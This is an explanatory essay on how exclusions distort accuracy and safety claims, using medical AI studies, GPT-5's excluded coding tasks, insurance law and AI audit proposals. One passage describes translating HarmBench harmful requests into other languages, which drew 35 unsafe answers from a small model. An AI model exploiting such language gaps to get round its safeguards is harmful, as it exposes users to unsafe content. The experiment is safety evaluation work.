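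Other conclusions change. *Generative enhancement of suboptimally opacified cerebral CT angiography for large-vessel occlusion detection* (October 2026) tested whether generative AI could improve poor brain scans enough for doctors to spot a blocked artery. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the doctors scored 0.850 with the poor images alone, 0.933 with the AI's images added, and 0.948 with a proper scan. Chance could easily explain the difference between the last two scores, so the AI's images looked about as good as a proper scan. The researchers then penalised readings that were unreadable, undecided or on the wrong side of the brain. The AI's images still beat the poor ones, by 0.880 to 0.756, but were now clearly worse than a proper scan, which scored 0.935.

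Counting the same cases in several ways can also expose mistakes. *Discordance between CECT and angiographic findings in severe acute pancreatitis-related hemorrhage* (June 2026) reports that CT had a specificity for bleeding of 80.0% when indeterminate scans were left out and 77.8% when they were counted as negative. But a negative scan is the correct result for a patient who isn't bleeding, so counting more scans as negative can't lower the specificity. Either one of the figures is wrong, or the researchers classified some patients differently in the two calculations.

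### Is the worst case unfairly harsh?

Statisticians at the University of Minnesota and a neurologist colleague thought so. Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, simulated thousands of meta-analyses of a test with a known accuracy and made some of the results unreadable. Leaving those results out gave nearly the right sensitivity and specificity. With a tenth of results unreadable, the intention-to-diagnose approach underestimated both by about 12% of their true value. Ma and colleagues also reanalysed the 26 heart studies with a method that treats unreadable scans as missing data:

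| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Missing-data method | 98.0% | 87.5% |
| Intention-to-diagnose | 91.7% | 76.2% |

The missing-data method assumes that results are "missing at random", meaning that, among patients with the same disease status and other recorded characteristics, the test would have been just as accurate on the unreadable scans as on the rest. Unreadable scans can still be more common among sick patients than healthy ones. Ma and colleagues built this assumption about accuracy into their simulations, so the simulations can't show whether it is true of real scans. The AI screening studies of diabetic eye disease give some reason to doubt it, because older patients and those with severe disease were more likely to have no result.

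Much of the disagreement is about what the number is supposed to measure. If a company claims that its software gives 95% of patients a correct diagnosis, it is accurate to score an unreadable scan as 0, because that patient didn't get a correct diagnosis. If the claim is only about how well the software reads good scans, a 0 is too harsh. A 0 was also harsh for OpenAI's missing tasks, because a task's failure to run on OpenAI's computers isn't evidence that GPT-5 couldn't solve it.

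The intention-to-diagnose approach is also harsh because it treats a missing result as no better than a wrong one. Where a wrong result would do more harm than a missing one, the evaluator should report the shares of right, wrong and missing results separately.

### When a middle estimate is defensible

A middle estimate assumes some plausible accuracy for the excluded cases. The simplest version assumes the same accuracy as for the covered cases, which leaves the headline figure unchanged. This is reasonable if the cases were excluded for a reason unrelated to their difficulty, such as a power cut that ruined a dozen test runs.

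If the excluded cases are known to be harder or easier, the evaluator can adjust for it. SWE-bench Verified has labels for how long an engineer would need for each task. In Vals AI's own run, GPT-5 solved 69% of all tasks:

- 84% of those that take under 15 minutes
- 65% of those that take between 15 minutes and an hour
- 26% of those that take one to four hours

Suppose 5 of OpenAI's 23 missing tasks had come from the first group, 12 from the second and 6 from the third. At these rates, GPT-5 would have solved about 14 of them, or 59%. This estimate could be wrong because the labels may not capture whatever made the tasks awkward enough to exclude.

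For OpenAI's exclusion, the simplest middle estimate would have been 74.9%, which is higher than the 72.8% that OpenAI later published for all 500 tasks. The published score was closer to the worst case of 71.5%. The estimate had seemed suitable because the reason for the exclusion was technical and OpenAI had fixed the list months before GPT-5's launch. But tasks with technical problems may also be harder. Epoch AI found that the tasks it dropped typically had tests that needed network access, or old code that conflicted with the software it depended on, and a model may struggle with such code too.

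An evaluator who uses a middle estimate should state the assumption behind it and also report the worst and best cases. A buyer who disagrees with the assumption can then substitute another.

### Testing a sample of the excluded cases

A better way to narrow the range is to run the system on some of the excluded cases. The evaluator should test all of them if there are only 23, but a random sample is enough if there are thousands, provided the evaluator draws it rather than the maker.

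Take the system with 99% accuracy and 80% coverage again, and suppose it gets 85 of 100 randomly chosen excluded cases right. The 95% margin of error on that 85% is about 7 points, so the system's accuracy on all the excluded cases is probably between 78% and 92%. Excluded cases make up only a fifth of the total, so the 7 points shrink to 1.4 in the overall figure:

| Excluded cases tested | Right | Overall accuracy |
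|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 79.2% to 99.2% |
| 100 | 85 | 94.8% to 97.6% |
| 200 | 170 | 95.2% to 97.2% |

A hundred tests reduce the range from 20 points to less than 3. They don't quite establish that the system reaches 95% overall, because 78% is just below the tipping point of 79%. Two hundred tests with the same success rate would. (These figures treat the 99% on covered cases as exact.)

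Some sampled cases may have no reliable right answer. The evaluator can count them first as failures and then as successes, as in the original bounds. If 10 of the 200 cases are like this, the overall range widens by only one point.

### The rule of three

Sampling can also show whether the maker applied its own exclusion correctly. A reviewer compares randomly chosen excluded cases with the written rule and looks for any that should have counted. If the reviewer checks 300 and finds none, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the excluded cases were wrongly excluded. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

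Under the rule of three, if *n* random checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. The limit is therefore about 3% after 100 clean checks and 0.1% after 3,000. The rule slightly overstates the limit for small samples, giving 25% for twelve checks when the exact figure is 22%. It no longer applies once the reviewer finds an error. Finding one wrongly excluded case in 300 checks raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

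The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong exclusion. If the reviewer notices only half of them, 300 clean checks put the limit at 2%. To measure the share noticed, the evaluator can mix in some covered cases disguised as excluded ones and count how many the reviewer catches. The sample also has to come from everywhere the maker applied the exclusion, because 300 photographs from one careful clinic reveal little about a less careful one.

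Whether it is acceptable for 1% of exclusions to be wrong depends on the guarantee. For the system with 99% accuracy, those wrongly excluded cases would be 0.2% of all cases. Even if the system failed every one of them, putting them back would lower its accuracy only from 99% to about 98.8%. For the system that fails once in 10,000 uses and excludes 2% of uses, the same 1% could triple the failure rate to about 3 in 10,000. To be confident that wrong exclusions add no more than a tenth to that failure rate, a reviewer would need to check about 6,000 excluded cases and find none that were wrongly excluded.

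## Deciding whether an exclusion is justified and wording it so that it can be checked

Checking thousands of excluded cases can show that a maker followed its own rule, but not that the rule was good. To judge the rule, an evaluator has to compare what users gain from the exclusion with what they lose, and decide who has the burden of proof.

### The case for exclusions

Exclusions show users where not to rely on a system. The FDA authorised the eye-screening software IDx-DR only for people aged 22 and over, so a clinic knows to send a 15-year-old with diabetes to a specialist. If the maker dropped the age limit and published one average accuracy figure for all ages, the guarantee would cover more people, but the clinic would know less about how well the software works for each patient.

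Exclusions also make testing possible. If a car test varies rain, light, speed, road type and traffic, with four settings for each, there are 1,024 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 runs per combination, or 307,200 runs in total. If the maker limits its claim to two settings of each condition, the test needs only 32 combinations and 9,600 runs, which might be practical.

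Some details have to stay confidential, because a company that publishes exactly which attacks its security isn't designed to stop gives attackers a list of things to try. In that case, it may be best for the company to publish a general description and give an auditor the precise one.

Finally, a maker can't take responsibility for everything. Joe Lam, who helped write standard AI exclusions for insurers, argues in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that underwriters with no exclusions "might just walk away from the risk". The argument is sound, although his employer supplies the exclusions. A company that had to pay for every misreading of its chatbot's answers would probably charge much more or refuse medical questions, and careful users would lose a useful service.

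Evaluators should also avoid penalising companies for disclosing their exclusions. LexisNexis stated its condition in the advertisement, while Workado left its condition out. If an evaluator marks both companies down equally for having an exclusion, other companies will have less reason to disclose theirs.

### Who should have to justify it

The maker usually benefits from an exclusion, chose its wording and holds the data on the excluded cases. An outsider would need that data to prove the exclusion unjustified, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on whoever benefits. Until they give a reason that somebody else can check, the evaluator counts the excluded cases as failures. A good exclusion takes little work to justify. OpenAI, for example, only had to name its 23 missing coding tasks and explain why they wouldn't run.

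A small company can't write a detailed report on every flooded road and blurred photograph, which is the main objection to requiring a justification for each exclusion. The amount of justification should therefore depend on how many cases the exclusion removes and how much harm they could do. One sentence is enough for an event that happens once in a million trips.

The party that benefits from an exclusion may also differ from the one that wrote it. Carmakers benefit from the $1,000 damage threshold in the US crash-reporting rules, but NHTSA set it, published its reasons and replied to the state officials who objected. Someone who disagrees with the threshold can still think this is the right way to justify an exclusion.

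### How courts treat an exclusion that swallows a promise

When a contract term has two reasonable meanings, courts have long tended to prefer the one that is worse for whoever drafted it. US courts read insurance exclusions narrowly for this reason, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026). An evaluator can apply the same rule when a maker guarantees a result "in typical use" without defining the phrase, and count a failure against the maker unless the use was untypical on every reasonable reading. The rule doesn't help with an exclusion that is very broad but clear.

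English law tests some exclusions for reasonableness. The *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977* applies, among other situations, when one business buys on another's written standard terms. The supplier can't rely on one of those terms to deliver something "substantially different from that which was reasonably expected", or nothing at all, unless the term is reasonable. Whoever relies on the term has to prove that it is.

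Under one of the Act's guidelines, if an exclusion applies when the customer fails to meet a condition, a court considers whether it was reasonable, when the contract was made, to expect that meeting the condition would be practicable. If a software manual tells recruiters to read all 500 applications in an afternoon, an exclusion that depends on their doing so would probably fail this test. The guidelines are formally for contracts involving goods, but courts use them more widely.

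When a supplier caps its liability at a fixed sum, the court also considers the supplier's resources and how far it could have bought insurance. A large AI company would find it hard to defend a $200 cap by arguing that it couldn't afford to pay more. It would have a better argument if insurers refused to cover AI.

The Act has limits as a model for AI. A court judges a term by what the parties knew, or should have known, when they made the contract. This avoids hindsight, but an exclusion that affects 2% of a system's use at signing might affect 20% two years later. The Act's main controls also don't apply to insurance policies, and separate legislation covers consumers.

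### An insurance policy that covered nothing

US insurance law has a close equivalent of the vacuous guarantee. Under the doctrine of illusory coverage, a court may refuse to enforce an exclusion that removes almost everything a policy appears to cover. *The Illusory Coverage Doctrine*, a law review comment, gives the example of a tavern whose liability policy excluded anything connected with selling or serving alcohol.

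The doctrine decided a dispute between DVO, which builds digesters that turn manure into gas for electricity, and its professional liability insurer, Crum & Forster. A customer sued DVO for breach of contract, and the court awarded $65,000 in damages and $198,000 in legal fees. The insurer refused to pay because the policy excluded claims "based upon or arising out of" breach of contract. As Anderson explains in *Insurance company's duty to defend and indemnify contractor*, DVO replied that it did all its work under contracts, so the exclusion left no cover.

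The trial court sided with the insurer, reasoning that the policy wasn't empty because it would cover a claim by a neighbour injured in a digester explosion. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in 2019 because Wisconsin law applied, and courts there read "arising out of" so broadly that the exclusion would remove the neighbour's claim too.

As a fallback, the trial court had also suggested rewriting the policy to cover neighbours and other third parties. According to Carlton Fields' *Cow Manure Meets Insurance Law*, the appeals court rejected this as well. A court that rewrites an illusory policy should give the policyholder the cover it reasonably expected, and DVO had no reason to expect a malpractice policy that excluded claims by its own customers. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to work out the new terms.

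The ruling on the fallback is the more useful one for an evaluator. A vacuity check shows only that a guarantee covers something, so a legal research tool that linked one citation in fifty would pass. The evaluator should also compare the covered cases with what a reasonable user would expect from the headline.

DVO's victory was unusual because courts often reject the argument that coverage is illusory if any cover remains. Coverage Opinions, an insurance law newsletter, contrasts the DVO decision with this pattern. *California Supreme Court Questions Existence of "So-Called" Illusory Coverage Doctrine* (Stern, Evans and colleagues, 2024) reports that in August 2024 California's highest court questioned whether the doctrine exists in that state.

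### The AI exclusions of 2026

The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional AI exclusions in January 2026 that also use the words "arising out of". One of them, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of 'generative artificial intelligence'", which it defines as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced a broader exclusion, for other types of policy, that applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. Harrington, in *AI Exclusions*, replaces "artificial intelligence" with "computers" in Berkley's wording and points out that a policy with that exclusion would be useless.

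Suppose an engineer uses a chatbot to draft a safety manual, the manual gives the wrong voltage, and a customer gets an electric shock. On a reading as broad as Wisconsin's, the injury could well count as arising out of generative AI. The standard exclusion removes few claims of this kind as long as few engineers use chatbots, but it could remove most of them once nearly all engineers do. An exclusion's share of cases can therefore rise without any change to its wording, which is a good reason to limit that share in advance.

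These policies aren't necessarily illusory today, since many injuries have nothing to do with AI. Insurance Journal reported in July that no leading court case had interpreted the exclusions and that nobody knew how many insurers would adopt them. Some may charge extra for AI risks instead.

### Where the comparison with AI claims fails

An insurance exclusion determines who pays for a loss, so a court can correct a bad one by making the insurer pay. Rewording an AI guarantee doesn't change what the software can do, such as whether it can read a blurred photograph. If an evaluator rewrote the guarantee to match what users had expected, it would usually be false, so the right correction is normally to narrow the headline claim.

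Contract law also mainly protects people who have contracts. DVO had an insurance policy, but a pedestrian has no contract with the maker of a robotaxi, and a policymaker has none with the AI maker whose benchmark score they rely on. Crum & Forster also had no control over how often digesters failed, whereas an AI maker controls both the system and the exclusion and can change either to improve its figures.

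### Proposals for AI research and audits

Contract law rarely reaches claims in AI safety research. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, published in May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues propose a rule for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Any paper claiming that an advanced model is safe enough would need a scope statement, which covers:

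- the version of the system that the researchers tested;
- the test environment, such as offline or in live use;
- the components present, such as monitoring or human review;
- the remaining uncertainty, such as the error rate of an AI judge.

A statement like this would have shown whether OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. If researchers can't show their evidence even to a confidential panel, they must "right-scale" the claim, which means weakening it to what they can support. They could still mention the result as background, but not as proof that a model is below a danger threshold.

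The proposal would cover only papers submitted to the conference, but companies make many of their safety claims in their own reports. The confidential panel would start with at most five papers per conference cycle. In the first year, reviewers would mainly check that the statement is present and coherent, which may not be enough. The proposal's sample submission describes training that "reduces refusal-rate" from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. The four items also omit how much real use falls outside the tested conditions.

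Benchmarks could declare their exclusions too. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that each benchmark should state which languages, jurisdictions and settings it does and doesn't represent. Gaikwad gave a small, old model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English safety test, along with translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers to the English requests and 35 to the 375 translated ones. Software did the translation and the grading, so some of the 35 may be errors.

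The experiment also has an exclusion. Gaikwad ran 100 requests but dropped 25 about copyrighted text from the results, because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones. That is a good reason, and the paper states it openly, but English probably did worse on the dropped requests. If the model failed all 25 in English and none in the other languages, the unsafe rates would be 25% for English and 7% for the rest, which would reverse the result. Gaikwad released the data, so readers can check how close the actual rates are to this extreme.

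A declared exclusion can still do harm for a long time. As Gaikwad recounts, the FDA kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993. The rule was public, and its defenders saw it as protection, but under it researchers collected their data mostly from men.

Confidential exclusions need a different approach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors secure access to AI companies' internal information. Each audit report would list what the auditors left out and why, for instance because the company denied them access. If the company had no adequate reason for refusing, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion. They could also widen the scope during an audit, since a narrow scope can let a company keep its commitments "in form but not in substance".

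The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend weeks or a few months on one system and rely largely on what the company tells them. This is very roughly estimated to cost $300,000 to $600,000. At the second, they read internal documents, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests, but could still miss a system that nobody told them about. This might cost $1 million or more. The two highest levels are meant to catch deliberate deception. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought the third was very difficult and the fourth infeasible, but hoped that both might be ready in 2027 if investment began soon.

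Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they stand to benefit from more audits. But they acknowledge the bigger conflict of interest, that companies often choose and pay their own auditors, and they want research on other ways to pay auditors.

### A vague exclusion, rewritten

Suppose the maker of an eye-screening system advertises that it "detects 90% of diabetic eye disease in normal use, excluding poor-quality images". Nobody outside the company can tell which images count as poor, or how many there are. A checkable version, with an invented adjudicator, might be:

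> The 90% figure leaves out a patient only if version 3.1 of the software displays "no result" after two retakes of each eye, or if staff cannot obtain a photograph. The maker lodged this rule with the regulator on 1 December 2026, and it applies to everyone who attends for screening in 2027. The Northfield Reading Centre, which the clinics appoint and pay, settles disputed cases without seeing the software's output. Every quarter the maker publishes how many patients attended and how many the rule left out, by reason, clinic and age group. The software must not show a diagnosis for patients the rule leaves out, and the clinic must offer each of them a specialist appointment within 14 days. If the rule leaves out more than 10% of patients in a quarter, the maker must count the excluded patients who have the disease as missed, and advertise the resulting figure instead.

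The 10% limit should come from what the clinics can handle. With 5,000 patients a quarter, it allows up to 500 extra specialist appointments.

| Part of the clause | What an evaluator can check |
|---|---|
| Observable trigger | The software's log, for a random sample of excluded patients |
| Fixed date | The regulator's copy, against the wording now in use |
| Named adjudicator | The rulings, and who paid for them |
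| Reported frequency | The maker's patient count, against the clinics' appointment books |
| Safe response | Whether the sampled patients saw a diagnosis, and when the clinic offered them an appointment |
| Limit on share | The percentage left out, from the published counts |

Suppose 5,000 patients attend in one quarter and specialists later examine all of them. The software gives no result for 400 (8%). Among the other 4,600 patients, 460 have the disease and the software catches 414, so the 90% claim is correct. The specialists also find the disease in 60 of the 400 excluded patients. If these count as missed, the software caught 414 of 520, or 79.6%. An outsider couldn't have calculated the 79.6% figure under the original wording.

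### How a maker could still game it

The maker could treat the limit as an allowance. At 8%, the maker has room for another 100 exclusions. Before fixing the software version, it could tune the software to display "no result" whenever the diagnosis was uncertain. Suppose this excludes 80 healthy patients and 20 whose disease the software would have missed. The software still catches the same 414 cases of disease, but out of 440 instead of 460, so the advertised figure rises from 90% to 94.1%.

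The figure that counts excluded patients as missed stays at 79.6%, because declining a case can never improve it. A better clause would therefore require the maker to publish both figures every quarter, even when it is under the limit. Having human graders check the rejected photographs would also help expose the tuning.

An overall limit on exclusions can be met even if one clinic excludes far too many patients. If one clinic excludes 150 of its 500 patients and the others exclude 250 of 4,500, the overall rate is 8%, but 30% of the patients at that clinic get no result. A separate limit for each clinic would prevent this. The maker might also advise clinics not to invite patients over 70, who would then never appear in the count of people who attended. The evaluator can detect this by comparing the ages of those who attended with the ages of all patients on the clinics' diabetes lists.

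The safe response has a loophole too, because a clinic could comply by offering appointments at a hospital that its patients can't reach. Counting completed appointments would close this loophole, but the maker would then take some of the blame for patients who don't turn up.
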